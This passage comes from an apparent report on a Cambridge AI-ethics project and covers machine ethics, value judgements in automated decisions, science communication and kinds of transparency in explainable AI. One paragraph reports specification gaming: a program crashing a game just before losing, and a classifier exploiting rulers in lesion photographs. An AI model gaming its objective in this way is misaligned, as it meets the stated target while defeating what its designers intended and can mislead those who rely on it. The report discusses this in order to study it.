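If Mittelstadt is right, a well-run public debate could settle a tension and a company could still ignore the result. Whittlestone and colleagues agree that principles must eventually become standards and regulation, but they write mostly about what the rules should take into account, while Mittelstadt writes about why anyone would obey them. His argument is weaker wherever laws passed since 2019 have given developers duties that courts or regulators can enforce.

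### Should machines make the value judgements?

Some researchers would like to hand part of this work to machines. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) examines attempts to build "ethical machines". Nyrup is the only project member among its authors, who also include Karina Vold and Adrian Weller.

The paper separates two meanings of the phrase. A machine is *ethically aligned* if its behaviour adequately preserves the interests and values of the people it affects. A cash machine that doesn't cheat its users is aligned in this respect, though it doesn't reason about ethics. A machine is capable of *ethical reasoning* if it can solve ethical problems that are difficult given the information it has. The authors understand machine ethics as the attempt to achieve alignment through ethical reasoning.

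Two medical examples show the difference. One machine monitors patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar and offers insulin when the level reaches a fixed threshold. Its decisions matter a great deal, but the only hard problem it solves is the factual one of estimating blood sugar. The other machine, a healthcare robot, has to find the ethical rule as well as apply it, because it learns from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health should override the duty to respect the patient's wishes.

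Cave and colleagues think there are good initial reasons to pursue such research, because it might improve the ethical alignment of people as well as machines. They also want more work on its risks. People disagree about ethics, so no machine will seem aligned to everyone. If machines became very good at moral reasoning, people might have to ask whether the machines had rights and responsibilities. The robot could also learn from bad examples. If it trained in a hospital whose staff overrode their patients too readily, it would probably do the same.

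Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave took a firmer line on government in *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, their submission to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethical standards. In *Why CSPL are reviewing artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2019), the committee had invited evidence on what AI would mean for the seven principles that public officials should follow. The submission argued that AI was most likely to affect objectivity, openness, accountability and leadership. For example, biased algorithms could make official decisions less objective, and opaque ones could make it harder for officials to be open.

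A council might use software to rank families for housing. The software can estimate how likely each family is to become homeless, but how much a child's asthma should count compared with three years on the waiting list is a value judgement. If the developers trained the software on past decisions, it would reproduce whatever weights the housing officers had used, including any the officers would be ashamed to defend in public.

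Any cut-off involves a value judgement, so the advice can't mean that software should contain none. A more workable version is that officials should choose the cut-off and answer for it, even if a machine then applies it thousands of times. That would allow the insulin machine but not the robot that works out its own rule. The drawback is that officials would have to settle the hard cases themselves, which would take longer.

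In *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), the Committee concluded that AI would not require any major change in how public bodies are governed, and it called for guidance on how equality law applies to AI. The submission had also warned of algorithmic bias, but so had many others by then, and it is unclear whether the submission influenced the Committee.

### What CFI kept

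The two project leaders' terms ended in March 2020, but CFI kept working on AI ethics. "Philosophy and Ethics of AI" became one of its research programmes, alongside programmes on trust and society, narrative and justice, kinds of intelligence, and AI's long-term future. Alexandrova's university profile, *Anna Alexandrova*, says she directed the programme and worked on the Nuffield report in that role. The University of Cambridge's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, a statement for a national research assessment, says Alexandrova and John led the programme from 2016 to 2019.

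The project involved the same two people in almost the same years. The programme probably grew out of the project, or the university used the programme's name for both. The new name mentions the ethics of AI but no longer the science of intelligence, and the focus of the workshops had already shifted in the same way.

Nyrup is the clearest link between the project and the centre's teaching of AI ethics. In his senior post at CFI, he led the development of a new master's degree, the MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, in 2021–22, and then handled its admissions. He also advised students on the part-time master's in AI Ethics and Society, and taught machine ethics on that course in 2022. The University of Cambridge describes the part-time course as being for professionals who work with AI. Nyrup left for Aarhus University in Denmark in 2023 and remains an associate fellow of CFI.

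Some outside evidence suggests that the writings mattered. The University of Cambridge's case study on CFI's influence lists both the tensions paper and the roadmap among the centre's most important research. It quotes Tim Gardam, then chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation, who wrote of the Ada Lovelace Institute that CFI's conclusions "are now reflected in the Institute's mission statement and strategy". Neither source is neutral, because the university wrote the case study to show that its research had made a difference, and Gardam's foundation had paid for the roadmap. But Gardam was well placed to know where the institute's ideas came from.

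The case study credits CFI as a whole and never mentions "Science, Value, and the Future of Intelligence". When Price called CFI's projects the "root structure" of its new community, he meant all of them. No annual report or other statement by CFI appears to credit this project with the programme or the degree, so its influence on the centre has to be inferred from the people and subjects involved. The inference is fairly strong for the programme, which had the same leaders, and weaker for the MPhil. Nyrup brought several years of work on the project to the new degree, but by 2021 so many people wanted to study AI ethics that CFI might well have started a degree without him.

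## Can scientists and AI developers deal with values by disclosing them?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the project's question about public communication as no less important than its questions about what to study and how. Stephen John, one of the project's two leaders, thinks openness about values can do harm, although an obvious answer to the question is that scientists should say when a finding depends on a value judgement and let people make up their own minds.

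### When openness backfires

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, which came out in 2018 while he was leading the project, John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. His case is climate science, not AI, and he starts from how people learn from experts whose work they can't check. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, explains that on John's account they rely on two assumptions:

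1. Scientific institutions work well enough that, when scientists assert something, the best explanation is that it meets scientific standards.
2. If a claim meets those standards, other people should accept it too.

People who deny climate change usually accept the second assumption but doubt the first, because they think money or politics explains what climate scientists say. Astrologers may satisfy the first assumption by following their own standards faithfully, but they fail the second because those standards give nobody else a reason to believe them.

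Openness can weaken the first assumption because many people have a false picture of good science. They may think scientists should never be dogmatic, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until someone gathers enough evidence for it. People with this picture may conclude that scientists are cheating when they see how scientists actually work.

Something like this happened in 2009, when private emails between climate scientists became public just before an international summit. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes a refusal to give data to a critic and a remark about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The public lost trust in scientists who deserved it, although closer inspection of the emails showed nothing like fraud. Moore blames most of the controversy on readers who misunderstood how scientists talk among themselves.

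John also defends some statements that aren't strictly true. Suppose a shepherd sees one wolf near the sheep but shouts that there is a pack, because the villagers wouldn't come out for one. The villagers are now wrong about the number of wolves, but they also believe something true and more useful, that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. A climate scientist might do it by giving a precise forecast where the evidence supports only a range. But John argues that scientists must not engage in "wishful speaking", or asserting poorly established claims to serve some other purpose, such as getting a law passed.

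Well-leading is the weakest part of John's position. Moore points out that it needs an audience that already trusts the speaker, and that it fails as soon as the audience finds out about it. Figdor objects that the shepherd uses the villagers' beliefs as tools, which is John's own complaint about wishful speaking. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects John's view as a form of paternalism. These objections are less effective against John's doubts about openness, because a scientist can keep some emails private without lying to anyone.

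Moore has a better reply to those doubts, which is that people seldom judge experts on their own. They rely on others they trust to look closely, such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper or a campaign group. During the AIDS crisis, ACT UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. If a few capable outsiders can examine the evidence and report back, it matters less that most people would misread it.

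The evidence on whether openness increases trust is mixed. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news increases trust while openness about bad news reduces it, and recommends correcting the public's idealised view of science instead of lying. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) takes the opposite view to John, arguing that people lose trust when they suspect someone is withholding information for their own good. Elliott and colleagues found in 2017 that scientists who were open about the values driving their work were most likely to lose credibility with people who didn't share those values. Hicks and Lobato did not find this effect in 2022.

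### Leaving the value judgements to others

Another reason to disclose values, whatever the effect on trust, is that people who rely on a scientific result also rely on the value judgements in it. Suppose scientists set a safety limit for a chemical and, where the evidence was unclear, gave more weight to the cost of regulation than to the risk of cancer. A councillor who adopts the limit without knowing this accepts their weighting without meaning to. If the scientists had told her, she could have asked for a new analysis.

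The philosopher Gregor Betz wants scientists to avoid making such judgements. He defends the value-free ideal because he thinks elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. He suggests that scientists who can't tell whether a low dose of dioxin causes cancer should hedge instead of choosing between "safe" and "dangerous". They can run the analysis with several models, readings of the data and standards of proof, and then report the whole range of results. If they know almost nothing, they can say so, and that statement may be as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises its authors to make weaker statements about things they understand less well.

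John replied in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* (2015) that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and that the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work. But he shares some of Betz's conclusion. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), he argues that moral and political values should play no part when scientists address the public, although his reasons are not purely scientific. One such reason might be that a public statement about a pesticide reaches both beekeepers and farmers, who fear opposite mistakes.

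Rune Nyrup, the project's researcher, raised three difficulties for Betz in 2022:

- Scientists make too many choices to analyse them all. Ten choices with two reasonable options each already give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.
- The public may not understand an accurate description of the uncertainty, which can require ideas such as imprecise probabilities or fuzzy logic.
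- Some expertise consists of skills and habits that scientists can't fully put into words. A technician may reject a blurred slide without being able to say exactly what was wrong with it.

Betz presents full disclosure as an ideal to aim for, so he can accept that nobody achieves it. Scientists could also analyse only the choices that make a real difference, but they would still have to decide which differences matter, and the public would need a way to learn about the remaining judgements.

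### Three kinds of transparency

Nyrup's article on this subject appeared two years after John and Alexandrova had stopped leading the project, but it has roots in the project's own period. He presented an earlier version at a conference in Oxford in 2018, and the Leverhulme Trust helped to fund the research through CFI. The article distinguishes three kinds of transparency. The clinic from the screening example, which had to choose a threshold for calling patients back, could offer all three:

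| Kind | What it discloses | What the clinic might say |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic transparency | The evidence, reasoning and uncertainty behind a decision | "This threshold misses 10 of 100 ill people and causes 180 false alarms." |
| Retrospective value transparency | The values that motivated or influenced the decision | "We thought a missed cancer was much worse than a false alarm." |
| Prospective value transparency | The values that the decision is likely to help or harm when people rely on it | "We will find more cancers early, but more healthy people will have biopsies." |

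Betz's proposal relies on the first kind. The other two allow experts to make value judgements as long as they tell people about them.

Researchers' choice of method can have effects they didn't intend. Randomised trials, which compare people who get a treatment at random with people who don't, are good at showing whether a policy works on average but usually show little about who gains and who loses. Researchers may prefer them purely for their rigour. If most do, a minister who wants to reduce inequality will have trouble finding useful evidence. She could learn about this problem from an account of the method's likely effects, but not from an honest account of the researchers' motives.

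Disclosure works only if the information reaches the right people, they understand it, and the experts know it themselves. The last condition is hardest to meet for prospective transparency, which requires experts to predict consequences. Experts may also mean something different by "justice" or "health" than their audience does.

### What explainable AI explains

AI developers have put much of their effort into explainable AI. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) describes one technique, LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates a complicated one on cases similar to the one being explained. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

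Nyrup classes most of these techniques as epistemic transparency, and thinks they share its limitations. They test only a few of the possible changes to the inputs, so users may wrongly conclude that the same symptoms would matter for the next patient. Many users can't interpret the statistics, and a list of influential inputs helps only those who know how the inputs relate to the disease. Developers often use machine learning because it finds correlations that nobody knew about, and in those cases even a specialist may be unable to tell whether an explanation is good.

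### Hiring, healthcare and a ruler

A company that wants software to find good job applicants has to define "good" precisely enough for a machine. Nyrup, following Passi and Barocas, calls this step problem formulation. Managers could label old CVs by how well each person worked in a team, but their labels would be unreliable and might reproduce their prejudices. Sales figures are easier to measure but leave out teamwork. The company must choose between a less reliable prediction of what it wants and a more reliable prediction of something narrower.

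Retrospective value transparency works well here. The designers know that they chose sales figures and can usually say why, and anyone who hears this can see what the choice leaves out. Explaining individual scores would help less, because it might show that a year in retail raised an applicant's predicted sales, but not whether high sales make someone a good employee. With prospective transparency, the designers could warn that cooperative people with modest sales will lose out, but they would have to foresee that effect. Retrospective transparency only requires them to remember their reasons.

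The same approach works less well for a real system that selected patients for extra healthcare programmes. Its designers used healthcare spending as a stand-in for healthcare need. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this disadvantaged Black patients, because they tended to have less money to spend on healthcare than other equally ill patients.

Suppose two equally ill patients spend $9,000 and $5,000 a year, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted spending is above $7,000. Even if the system predicted both sums to the dollar, the programme would reject the second patient, who needs help as much as the first. A correct explanation of that patient's score, or a correct estimate of its uncertainty, would still be about spending rather than need.

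Nyrup treats this as a case of inductive risk, since the system's mistakes harm one group more than another. Retrospective transparency deals with part of the problem, because designers can disclose how much weight they gave to each kind of error and whether error rates differ between groups. But those calculations assume that the data are right, and here the data measured the wrong thing. If the designers chose spending because the records were plentiful, they could say so truthfully without revealing any harm. Revealing it takes prospective transparency, which means checking the system against independent evidence, such as how ill the patients actually are, and telling people the effects of relying on it. This doesn't settle what to do next, because data on illness may be scarcer and a system that uses them could make more mistakes overall.

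This case differs less from the hiring case than Nyrup suggests. Using spending in place of need is also problem formulation, and a designer who had to defend that choice in writing might have remembered that poor people often go without care. The main difference is that the effect of this choice was harder to foresee than the effect of judging employees by their sales.

Disclosing values can be harder still when a system meets its stated target in a way that its designers didn't intend, which is known as specification gaming. One program learned to crash a computer game just before losing. Another, which classified skin lesions, learned that the malignant ones in its training photographs were more likely to have a ruler next to them.

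Knowing the designers' motives doesn't help identify these tricks, because the designers didn't choose them. Explainable AI might have exposed the program's reliance on the ruler with a heatmap, an image that highlights the influential parts of a photograph. The mistake would have been obvious because everyone knows that rulers don't cause cancer. But if the heatmap had highlighted a faint texture in the skin, doctors might not have known whether the texture was a newly discovered sign of cancer or as irrelevant as the ruler.

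That leaves prospective transparency, which requires designers to test the system thoroughly, for instance on photographs without rulers. But they can only report problems they recognise, and some solutions are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Suppose a hospital sets its software to reduce the average wait for surgery, and the software puts the shortest operations first. The average falls, but a patient who needs a nine-hour operation keeps moving down the list. Some managers would call this a success. Nyrup worries that such results become harder to anticipate, or even notice, as tasks become more complex.

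### Explanations for different people

If no single kind of disclosure is enough, it makes sense to ask what a particular person needs to know. Nyrup and Robinson develop this idea for medicine in *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022), which also appeared after the leaders' terms. They observe that researchers increasingly see explainability as dependent on context, audience and purpose, rather than as a single property to measure and maximise. Without a shared definition, researchers from different fields may misunderstand one another.

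Different people may need different explanations of a program that looks for lung cancer. A radiologist may want to know which part of the scan influenced the result. The patient may want to know how likely it is to be wrong, and a regulator whether the program works equally well in every hospital. A heatmap shows only what the radiologist wants to know. On this approach, anyone who calls a system "explainable" also has to say to whom and for what purpose. Someone also has to decide whose purposes come first, which is a value judgement. A hospital, for example, might well put the doctor's before the patient's.

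After moving to Aarhus, Nyrup revised the framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), which treats explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. The paper draws on activity theory, which studies what people do in terms of their goals, tools and surroundings. Its three cases are feature attribution (techniques like LIME that show which inputs affected a model's output), interface design, and classroom lessons about AI.

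The first case is a standard technique of explainable AI, but the other two broaden the subject. The second adds the tools through which people encounter an explanation, and the third adds teaching, which researchers usually study separately. A pupil who changes a photograph and sees the program's answer change is taking part in an explanation, even without a written one. Nyrup and colleagues still want explanations to be faithful to what the system does, but think their quality also depends on whether they fit the participants' goals, tools and situation. This approach could help the public understand technical information. It helps less with specification gaming, because a pupil or a doctor may not think to try the one change that would reveal it.

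### Is reliability enough?

Many patients take aspirin without knowing how it works, because it has worked for others. Durán defends a similar view of algorithms, called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if it came from a reliable system, one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. Nobody needs to trace how the system reached the output. The evidence for its reliability comes from its technical performance, the scientific practices around it, and the social processes by which researchers come to accept it as reliable.

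One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Someone who favours transparency would justify the result by showing how the system connected the drug to proteins involved in infection. Durán would ask how well people had designed, tested, used and maintained the system.

A high accuracy score is not enough to show that a system is reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the first result was genuine. Durán still considers the system unreliable. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, and a mistaken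 model can make accurate predictions, as Ptolemy's model of the planets did.

The face classifier has the same flaw as the healthcare system. Its "criminals" were people convicted of crimes or wanted for them, so even a perfect score would have shown only that it could recognise people who had come to the attention of the police and courts. Durán's theory is about when to believe an output. It can't replace the disclosure of values, because a system can be extremely reliable at predicting something its users shouldn't be asking about.

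In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose giving doctors "institutional explanations" of why a medical AI system is reliable, suitable for its task and properly adjusted to the place where they use it. They think that neither explaining each of the system's decisions nor pointing to its high accuracy is sufficient. Institutional explanations cover design decisions, so they could include the choice of target.

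Doctors may still need to understand individual results. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opaque systems are a problem partly because they can make it harder for clinicians and machines to reach good decisions together. Suppose a program that answers only "cancer" or "no cancer" is right in 95 cases out of 100. A doctor who overrules it four times will do better than the program only if it was wrong in at least three of those four cases. She can't tell from the 95% figure which cases to overrule, but an explanation showing that the program had relied on a ruler in the photograph would help her choose.
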